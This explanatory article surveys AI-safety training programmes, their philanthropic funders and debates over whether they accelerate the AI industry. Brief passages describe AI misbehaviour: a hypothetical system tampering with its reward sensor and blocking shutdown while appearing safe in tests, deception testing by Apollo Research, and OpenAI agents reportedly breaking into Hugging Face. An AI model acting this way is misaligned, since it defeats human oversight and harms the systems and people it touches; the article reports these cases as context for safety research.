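# AI-safety training programmes for students: who funds them, and whether they enlarge the industry they mean to restrain

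## What the programmes are and what the dispute is about

AI-safety training programmes are scholarships, campus clubs, courses and fellowships that bring students and recent graduates into work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philanthropic donors have paid for them since the mid-2010s. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A student might first meet the subject in a reading group, then take a course, spend a summer on a research project under a mentor, and look for a job. Much of the dispute over the programmes arises because some of these jobs are at the companies that build advanced AI.

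### The terms

Safety work is research, engineering or policy work meant to reduce harm from AI systems, wherever someone does it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a range of examples. A plain one is testing whether a language model will explain how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. A more speculative one is "debate", a method for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. The system defends its answer against challenges from a second system, often a copy of itself. The hope is that a person who could not have checked the answer can still judge which system won the argument and use that judgement to correct the first system.

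Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) quotes Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. That is clearly capabilities work, but other cases are harder to classify. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce abuse and also makes it a better product. Work like this, which makes AI safer but also more capable or easier to sell, is usually called dual-use research.

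A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies employ people for both safety work and capabilities work, so knowing where a graduate works is not enough to know which kind of work they do.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A Stanford class on preventing extinction covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI, according to a July 2023 Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, illustrated how AI could pose such a risk. Engineers often train a system to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A capable enough system with enough access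 to the world could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off or reversing the change. The system might look safe in every test beforehand, because this strategy only becomes available outside the test.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. In its early years it urged graduates in rich countries to take well-paid jobs and give the money away, for example to buy mosquito nets for places with malaria. Over time the movement gave more priority to AI and less to global poverty, and its members provided much of the early money and many of the early recruits for AI safety work.

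Field-building, which the funder Coefficient Giving calls capacity-building, means spending money or effort to increase the number and skill of people in a field. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, is field-building, while the papers its fellows write are safety work. Coefficient Giving's standing call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, makes a similar distinction. The funder is unlikely to pay for a university laboratory's research in general, but it may pay for a training programme that the laboratory hosts. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term more loosely, and its *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts podcasts and grantmaking as field-building too.

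Not everyone in the field uses the broad definition of safety work given above. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count, including research on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They also observe that safety researchers often treat those subjects as marginal and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. The training programmes grew out of this narrower definition. In 2016 Karnofsky listed misuse of very powerful AI and accidents with it as the funder's top concerns, and said the funder was "tentatively less likely to focus on" job losses and inequality.

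### The kinds of programme

Five kinds of programme matter for the dispute.

- **Doctoral scholarship:** money for a PhD student who works on a safety topic. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists a student at the University of Cape Town who is a PhD fellow of the Cooperative AI Foundation.
- **Paid campus organiser:** a salary for a student who runs a university club. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's university fellowship offered undergraduates up to $80,000 a year.
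- **Introductory course:** readings and teaching for newcomers, online or on campus. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on technical safety and on AI governance.
- **Mentored research fellowship:** a fixed period of work on a project under an experienced person. MATS is the best-known example, and its mentors are not all researchers: in the stream that MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises, fellows work as junior grantmakers for the funder itself.
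- **Policy placement:** a salary for someone who works for a time in a government office or think tank. Fellows of the Horizon programme have gone to the US Department of Defense and to congressional committees.

There are also shorter programmes, such as bootcamps and retreats, and career advice. Organisers call the whole sequence, from campus group through course and fellowship to job, a training pipeline. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, describes the careers of some people who went through it. One of them, Gabe, got a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject, and went to a long workshop in California. The next winter he attended a bootcamp on interpretability, the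 study of what goes on inside a model. He later became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team, the campus club, and several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI. Adam started in the same club's reading group, met a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research at one of the club's retreats, did MATS at Redwood and stayed there.

Bergal chose both men as examples of people doing high-impact work. A critic who thinks that nobody should help OpenAI would count Gabe's career as a failure of the programme, even if the critic and Bergal agreed on every fact about it.

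### How they arose

Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He gave his reasons in the companion post that contains the reward-sensor example. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would, within 20 years, change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and he saw few organisations ready to take money for reducing the risks. Much of the near-term goal was therefore to have more people, preferably with technical training, thinking about the problem, and one planned kind of grant was "pipeline building" through fellowships. 80,000 Hours says that the field barely existed before 2017.

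This plan did not include restraining the industry. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to be good for the world on balance. He believed regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or worse, partly because it would slow systems he considered useful and mostly harmless. He also worried that paying people to talk about misuse might bring on such regulation. Sources differ on what he wanted the recruits to do. The Anchorage Daily News report says the aim was for young people to enter top companies and press for change from the inside. The 2016 post on the philanthropic case is vaguer, describing people who know both machine learning and its risks. If the newspaper is right, a graduate who takes a job at a frontier developer is doing what the funder hoped for.

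The programmes multiplied in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy issued a call for outreach projects in 2021. Full-time Stanford students started MATS, originally called SERI MATS. Ryan Kidd, a physics PhD student in Queensland, took the first round of the AI Safety Fundamentals course and then joined the MATS pilot. He sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped to lead it since late 2022. Gabriel Mukobi, another Stanford student, announced a campus safety group in the summer of 2022, with a diagram showing the pipeline as the trunk of a tree. In the 18 months to July 2023, such groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

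OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of this growth, and interest spread well beyond the groups that had been funding it. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed an open letter asking the industry to pause. In May his colleague Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. By that summer 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussion courses, and the university was preparing a regular class on the subject, to be taught by a postdoctoral fellow. The grants and ChatGPT arrived within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise in student numbers after 2022.

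### Two claims that people run together

Critics of the programmes make two different claims, often in the same breath.

One claim is that the programmes make more powerful AI systems arrive sooner by adding people and ideas to AI development. The people are graduates who take jobs at frontier developers, and the ideas are techniques that begin as safety research and end up in products. Whether the claim is true of a given programme depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A computer scientist who would have joined OpenAI anyway does not speed up its work by taking a safety course first. If the course moved her from capabilities work to safety work inside the company, it may even have slowed development a little.

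The people who make this claim mostly share the worry about extinction. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. She told Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues against taking a safety job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and because research on a dangerous capability can give other researchers the idea of building it. His argument applies to student programmes only to the extent that they fill such jobs.

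Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), which comes from outside the movement, makes a similar criticism about an earlier period. It blames AI-safety advocates for inspiring the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superhuman AI was possible and would be immensely powerful. That may be true of the writings and conversations of the early 2010s. But the charge cannot apply to Open Philanthropy's pipeline, because OpenAI was already operating when Karnofsky announced the new priority.

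The other claim is that donors and companies decide which problems students learn to work on. They can do this by funding some topics and not others, writing the reading lists, and choosing the mentors. AI-ethics researchers tend to make this claim, among them Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, who holds that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of harms that are already happening. Some academics close to the field make it too. Paul Edwards, who helped create the Stanford class on extinction, told the reporter for the Anchorage Daily News piece that online forums were taking the place of peer review in AI safety, bypassing academia. Companies are involved because their staff also teach. An OpenAI employee, for example, developed the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that a field's boundaries matter because they affect what its researchers read, whom they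 work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts.

Either claim could be true and the other false. If a fellowship lets every participant choose a topic freely and half of them go on to train larger models, it speeds up AI development without any donor having set the agenda. If a donor pays twenty doctoral students to work on a mathematical theory of rational agents that no company ever uses, the donor has decided what they study, but development goes no faster. The remedies also differ. Keeping graduates out of frontier developers would not help a student who wanted to study racial bias in mortgage algorithms, and adding a week on bias to the syllabus would not slow AI development.

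Funders have acknowledged both worries. Bergal concedes that capacity-building can do harm, for instance by empowering people who later make things worse, though she thinks the good has substantially outweighed the harm. In 2016 Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, in which close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced the funder's views too much.

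### The opposite charge

A third group says that the safety movement, and the money behind the programmes, holds AI back. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes its two overlapping camps. Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible for the sake of medicine and prosperity, and the "tech right" adds that regulation could give China the lead. The group includes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman. The three founded a political action committee that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. Brockman is therefore paying to defeat allies of the safety people whom Elmore accuses of serving OpenAI.

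David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, gave the charge its best-known name when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by effective-altruist billionaires, as Fortune (2025) reported. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. Critics pressed the accusation harder in September 2026, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published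 in The Stanford Review, a partisan student newspaper, used old forum accounts, former employers and political donations to link organisers of an open letter for a slowdown to effective altruism. Such links show that people know one another and share funders, but not that they planned a campaign together.

These critics object mainly to lobbying and publicity, and they treat training programmes as a source of staff. Their charge is compatible up to a point with the speed claim, though the two sound like opposites. One graduate of a campus group can help train Anthropic's next model while another drafts a bill in a Senate office to delay it. Palladium makes both charges, blaming the same movement for inspiring the laboratories and for lobbying to regulate them.

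## Who pays, through which grants, and why

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. The total came to about $7 billion between 2011 and September 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Other donors have begun to contribute, and gave over $200 million in 2025, Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026). Coefficient gave a reporter for Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* one example of this outside money, $300 million for global health and wellbeing. The AI training programmes therefore probably still depend on the couple. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

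### Grants to individual students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for doctoral students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* puts the cost of the 2022 class at about $1.84 million over five years for eleven students. The three previous classes had 22 students in total and cost about $5.6 million. The average across all four classes was roughly $226,000 per student, or $45,000 a year for a student funded for the full five years. Some students did not need funding for that long. Adam Gleave, for example, was already in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley when he joined the 2022 class.

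Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and it wanted people who would make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Within that focus, fellows had broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable. Gleave studied how one AI player can make another fail by behaving in a seemingly random way. Daniel Kunin, at Stanford, used tools from physics to model how neural networks learn. A good theory of learning could help people make networks safer and also train them more cheaply, so even a scholarship from a safety funder can pay for dual-use research.

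Five of the eleven students in the 2022 class also held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. The fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Open Philanthropy and the institute split the cost of these five students equally, which partly explains why the 2022 class cost less per head than the earlier ones. The two donors had different aims. In March 2023 the institute used an open letter to ask the industry to pause, while Open Philanthropy had begun its AI programme with doubts about regulation that would slow the technology down.

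Smaller funds make grants to individuals who are not on a programme. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the career of Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD in machine learning in 2022 when the Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective-altruist grantmaker, paid him to do safety research on the side. He then paused the PhD, did MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that he had wanted to do safety work but worried about whether it was financially responsible, and that the grant removed that worry. Donors in the field later also supplied the starting capital for Apollo, where he is chief executive.

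For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave money through the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. According to Transformer, nonprofits that had planned around promised grants did not get them, and some that had already received money faced demands to return it. The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

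### Grants to organisations, and the move to Kairos

Much of the money now reaches students through organisations. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists $2,344,072 for the 2025 AI fellowships of ERA, a research programme; $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy; $1,647,005 for the London Initiative for Safe AI; and $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina. The London grant is a core grant, given for "general support", which the organisation may spend on rent, salaries or anything else it needs. ERA's money is for a named programme, so one could in principle work out a cost per fellow. This isn't possible for the London grant, because the same desks and staff serve students, independent researchers and visitors.

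Open Philanthropy used to pay the organisers of campus groups directly. Between 2022 and 2024 it recommended about $6.8 million to organisers at more than a hundred places, from Yale to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, according to its *University Organizer Fellowship*. The money covered groups devoted to effective altruism and rationality as well as AI safety. At about $2.3 million a year, the scheme was cheap by the funder's standards, although campus clubs get a great deal of attention in the press.

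In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the scheme and handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a small field-building nonprofit. Open Philanthropy said in the announcement that it prefers to move small grants programmes elsewhere when it can. It had already passed effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, but had seen no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups until then. It added that the change "doesn't reflect any change in our thinking about their value", and that organisers would benefit from more active support than it had given them.

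Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* sets out the new terms. Pathfinder combines the old grants with the mentoring Kairos already offered organisers, and funds groups at similar levels to before. Only groups that work on AI safety or policy qualify. A club without its own legal entity gets a payment card with a spending cap, whereas Open Philanthropy sent money to the organiser's bank account. Organisers who want money without mentoring can apply to a separate programme at any time of year.

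Bergal still named university groups among her team's biggest grantees in 2026, so Coefficient Giving probably continues to fund many of the clubs indirectly. However, Kairos now largely decides which clubs to support.

### What the $150 million includes

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, as Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. Each person therefore accounts for nearly $14 million, which helps to explain why the team would rather fund one intermediary than assess a hundred clubs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation was about a tenth of the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, and his other comparisons imply that the Gates Foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year. On those figures,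 capacity-building took between a seventh and a fifth of Coefficient's giving.

People often quote the $150 million as if it were spending on students, but it covers much more. Besides MATS, BlueDot Impact and the university groups, Bergal's list of the biggest grantees includes:

- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups;
- Constellation, a centre in Berkeley that houses safety organisations and runs fellowships;
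- the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace for researchers;
- Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI and publishes Transformer;
- 80,000 Hours, and the events of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

The team also pays for online discussion. Open Philanthropy lists two 2023 grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, totalling $2.96 million over two years, most of it for the forum LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. It also lists a much smaller grant for a biosecurity course in Cambridge. Bergal wants more workshops for policymakers, journalists and mid-career professionals, who are not students either. Her total is therefore an upper limit on the team's 2025 spending on student programmes, and the true figure could be well below it.

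### Why funders think training is worth the money

The main argument is that recruiting can multiply one person's contribution. Suppose someone who does useful work on AI risk has a little spare time. She can put it into her own work, or she can use it to persuade an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of his life. If he agrees, a little of her time has added a whole career of work. Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to win over people as able as she is.

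On Bergal's argument, a funder can accept many failed attempts at recruitment. Let the value of the recruiter's own career be 1, and let *t* be the share of it she spends recruiting. Let *p* be the chance that she brings in someone who would not have come otherwise, and *q* the value of that person's career relative to hers. The expected total is 1 − *t* + *pq*, so recruiting is worthwhile whenever *pq* is larger than *t*. If she spends 5% of her career recruiting and is certain to bring in an equal, the total is 1.95, which is the near-doubling that Bergal describes. If she has only a one-in-five chance of bringing in someone half as useful, she still adds 0.1 and gives up only 0.05.

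Bergal concludes from this that many recent hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help to lead field-building organisations and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that he did not know how many of them had the ability, but he thought that those who did should seriously consider it.

The weakest number in the formula is *p*, because some graduates who take a safety job would have taken one anyway. Bergal relies on her team's surveys of what influenced people's careers and on testimonials that she admits she selected. But Julian Hazell, whose endorsement appears in her post, believes he would probably have entered the field anyway, and that the programmes made him useful much sooner. Hazell, who works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, had one of the funder's career-development grants and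 a fellowship at GovAI, a policy research centre. If he is right, the programmes added a few years of his work to the field, which is much less than a whole career but may still be good value.

A recruit can also do harm, which makes *q* negative. If nine recruits in ten each do work worth 1, and the tenth joins a frontier developer and helps build something dangerous, the programme does more harm than good once the tenth person's damage exceeds 9. Bergal's belief that the good has outweighed the harm implies that such cases are rare or mild. Someone who agrees with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US may think that one gifted researcher in the wrong place does more harm than nine well-placed researchers do good.

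Readers of Bergal's post raised two more concerns. One asked about the good lost when people leave other valuable work, such as feeding the homeless or public health, which the simple version of the argument ignores. Another expected that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own ability to do research. The replies to this were that policy and communications work is less affected, and that some university students have done useful work within a year of getting involved. The second reply matters to anyone who expects transformative AI soon, since a doctoral student who starts now may finish too late.

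Hazell made the case for training programmes in 2025, after two years as a grantmaker. He argued that safety organisations compete for a small pool of people who can contribute at once, while many capable applicants fail because they lack training and contacts. A fellowship, he said, can provide both at a cost of about three months' salary. Several programmes had told him that applications were growing steeply, which he took as a sign that the talent existed. He also argued that funding people is a safe bet when nobody knows which research or policy will matter, because people can change direction.

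I think his point about flexibility is the best of these, but it has the same weakness as the multiplier argument, since people who can change direction can also move into capabilities work. The application numbers are weaker evidence than he suggests. They measure how many people want a place, and they would grow the same way whether the fellowships were producing safety researchers or serving as a respected route into well-paid AI jobs. A programme that gets thousands of applications for a few dozen places also takes up a lot of rejected applicants' time. To show an excellent return, he would have to compare a programme's cost with the careers it changed, and he doesn't do this in his published case.

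### The donors' ties to AI companies

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. The transfer deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but whoever controls the stake will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

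Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and announced its interest in AI in 2016, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and it requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But as Transformer points out, Karnofsky himself has observed that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that depended on those donations would have an obvious reason not to offend employees who own shares in Anthropic, even if it owned none itself.

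Students meet Anthropic through the same network. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised to give away a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, a charity close to the movement, according to Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*.

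Elmore has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Its ties to Anthropic make the charge plausible but do not prove it. Karnofsky was already sceptical of regulation that would slow AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and a funder that held to his view would have turned PauseAI down even with no stake in the company. The ties may still have made it harder for the funder to change its mind later. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that Coefficient shares many interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired away one of his colleagues.

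### How far future giving depends on share sales

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create some $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckons that if the new donors spend a tenth of that each year, American philanthropy will gain around $40 billion annually across all causes. If only 1% of that went to AI safety training, it would be $400 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave for all purposes in 2025.

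Of the two companies, only Anthropic had listed by early December 2026. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has still to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026. It now aims for the first half of 2027 and has struggled to complete a private funding round smaller than the one it wanted, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

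Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and estimates of what that is worth have risen with the company's value:

| When | Basis of the estimate | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Company worth $380 billion (Transformer) | $37.8 billion |
| October 2026 | Forbes's estimate of each founder's wealth (Spear's) | $86.8 billion |
| November 2026 | Offer price of the shares (KSL) | $112 billion |

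The shares have since fallen below the offer price and then climbed to 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the higher price, the pledge would be worth about $160 billion. The swing of roughly $50 billion within a few weeks is over 300 times what the capacity-building team gave in 2025.

Little of this money can arrive yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell the bulk of theirs. The co-founders may have to wait a year. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That stake is worth $55 billion to $75 billion at the offer price, depending on how one counts the shares. The company also matches employees' gifts of stock with its own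 shares. Ben Morton Wright, who advises wealthy donors, told Spear's before the listing that he had seen no hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

The expected money is nevertheless already affecting plans. In September, Coefficient was on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total, and Berger has said that it may grow a lot because it wants to spend faster in response to the AI boom. One reader of Bergal's post argued that once Anthropic's donors have their cash, the field will run short of good people to spend it on, so it should start training them now.

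Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which has taken on MATS fellows. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and OpenAI later brought it in to analyse how OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. The example supports her conclusion only loosely, because Coefficient's money still came mainly from Moskovitz's fortune, which began with Facebook. Her worry is better founded for the years ahead. If gifts of Anthropic stock come to pay for the fellowships, the people who run them will know that the pause Elmore campaigns for would probably shrink their budgets.

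### Public money

Governments also pay for some training of this kind. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, supports SAINTS, a doctoral centre at the University of York whose students work on the safety of AI systems. The centre's public funding depends on how much the government decides to spend on research, not on an AI company's share price. Berger thinks governments move too slowly to do the whole job. He told Smith that state AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise that regulators may later hire.

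Public scholarships would partly address the complaint that a few rich donors decide what students learn. They would do less to address the complaint that training speeds up AI, because a York graduate is as free as a MATS fellow to take a job at Google DeepMind.

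## Campus groups and introductory courses

Many students begin AI-safety training in a campus reading group or a short online course. Stanford's group is a good case study because Gabriel Mukobi published his plan for it before its first full year, and a newspaper described the results a year later.

### Recruiting at Stanford

Stanford's effective altruism club had been running events on AI, some of which drew students the organisers had never met. Mukobi explained in *The Tree of Life* (2022) that several of these students had heard of the club's introductory programme and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt that the club had become all about AI. The organisers therefore split off a group, Stanford AI Alignment, that could recruit people with no interest in effective altruism. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but Mukobi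 also used the word for policy work on existential risk.

Mukobi planned to start with mass emails, short announcements in lectures, and an introductory session with free food and books. Students who wanted more would join a reading group, where he expected many to drop out. The organisers would then make the most promising remaining students "core members", with regular one-to-one advice, weekly co-working sessions and invitations to private retreats. He promised these members that the group would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment". He roughly estimated that four organisers, each working ten hours a week, could support 64 people in reading groups and 20 core members. His main measure of success was the number of students who took up alignment careers because of the group.

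The Washington Post quoted Mukobi's intention to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning professors who doubted that alignment was worth working on, but left out his conditions. He still meant to ask such professors for a few minutes at the start of a class, and he planned to avoid them only until the group had a firmer reputation, and perhaps until alignment and capabilities researchers were on better terms. He also hoped to attach the group to one of two existing Stanford centres. In context, the policy looks more like caution about a new club's reputation than an attempt to hide from the faculty. It still had a drawback, because sceptical professors were well placed to show beginners where the arguments were weak, and Paul Edwards's complaint that the field bypasses academic experts has some force here.

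In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint of the Post's article, he offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He wrote that AI could bring a world without disease or poverty, or else human extinction. He did not mention effective altruism. The omission fits the reason for splitting the group off, but it also meant students could not tell from the email which movement the group came from.

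The count of 100 students by July 2023 covers people who finished the group's introductory and intermediate discussions. It doesn't measure how many changed their career plans. The 100 may not have gone through the process Mukobi had designed, since he added a note in June 2023 that the group had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans. The plan is therefore better evidence of what the organisers wanted than of what they did. Mukobi went on to research ways of evaluating and securing language models and preventing their misuse, according to his website.

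He had also considered the risk that recruits would end up in capabilities work, but he expected close supervision to steer most of them away from it. Even if the group produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, he thought it would do more good than harm, because industry already employed many capabilities researchers and only a small fraction of their research was likely to bring powerful AI sooner. This argument is hard to reconcile with another part of the plan, where he defended broad recruitment as a way to find exceptional students. If such students went into capabilities work, they would be unusually likely to produce research that brought powerful AI sooner.

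### Harvard's group

The Harvard AI Safety Team, now called the AI Safety Student Team, also began in spring 2022. At first about 15 students met weekly to eat dinner, read papers in silence and discuss them. That autumn, organisers at Harvard and MIT ran a joint introductory programme. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled in 13 reading groups. About 60 were still attending near the end of term, according to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022).

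The organisers presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and secondarily as a way to do good. They advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked students to message their friends. They thought this worked well, though attendance fell further at MIT, where they had started late and had no office. They also regretted leaving recent interpretability research until the seventh and eighth weeks. Many participants had left by then, and it was among the favourite material of those who stayed.

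A technical pitch can attract students who enjoy the problem but don't accept the argument for worrying about it. An organiser of a new group at the University of Southern California commented that a good number of its members were still unconvinced that advanced AI threatened humanity's survival this century, and that coding assignments had seemed more popular than the conceptual readings. One of the Harvard and MIT mentors replied that some of the research projects were probably useless for alignment but would teach research skills. Students can also use those skills in capabilities work. The technical pitch may therefore do little to select for people who care about safety, so later stages of the pipeline would have to do that.

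Harvard's group, AISST, has had more contact with professors than Mukobi first planned for Stanford's. It lists the law professors Larry Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain and the computer scientist Boaz Barak among its past guests, along with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It advertises connections to both companies as a benefit of membership. Staff from both companies and from Open Philanthropy attended the 2022 retreats. A Harvard student could therefore meet people from the main donor and two frontier developers within a term of joining a reading group.

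AISST had 35 members in March 2023, with roughly 50 more students in its fellowship, according to The Harvard Crimson. A year later, Harvard Magazine (2024) reported that the university still had not officially recognised the group and that a philanthropic donor was funding its office and operations. The group has since come closer to the university's institutions. The *Open House Handout* (2025) from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society, describes the group alongside the centre's own opportunities for students. Demand has also held up. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* was open for applications again in spring 2026, and in the past it accepted about half of more than 100 applicants.

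### What the introductory course teaches

Mukobi planned to put Stanford's newcomers through a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and the Harvard organisers adapted it for theirs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. The course, later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals, began as an attempt to fix a failing reading group in Cambridge, England. Newcomers came once and didn't return because they could not follow the discussion, while experienced members grew tired of explaining the basics. Dewi Erwan noticed the problem and worked on a curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. When the pandemic came, Erwan opened the course online, and 230 people applied for its second round. Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, kept maintaining the curriculum after he joined OpenAI.

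In the version Ngo published in late 2021, groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for an hour and a half a week. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the weekly topics were:

1. what artificial general intelligence is and when it might arrive;
2. how such systems could acquire goals their designers did not intend;
3. how those goals could lead to catastrophe, and what kinds of solution there might be;
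4. training systems on human examples and ratings;
5. splitting a hard task into pieces that people can check, and debate between AI systems;
6. interpretability, and mathematical theories of how an agent relates to its environment (agent foundations);
7. governance.

Participants then spent several weeks on their own project. About half the course covered the case for worrying, and half covered technical responses. One week was on governance, and none was on biased algorithms or privacy.

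After taking the course, one early participant objected that all the required readings in the second week assumed an advanced system would have large-scale goals. He had believed this followed automatically from how AI works, until he learned otherwise from another text in the course. Students can evidently pick up an assumption from a reading list without anyone arguing for it. Ngo agreed that the question was important and swapped in a reading by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that discussed it.

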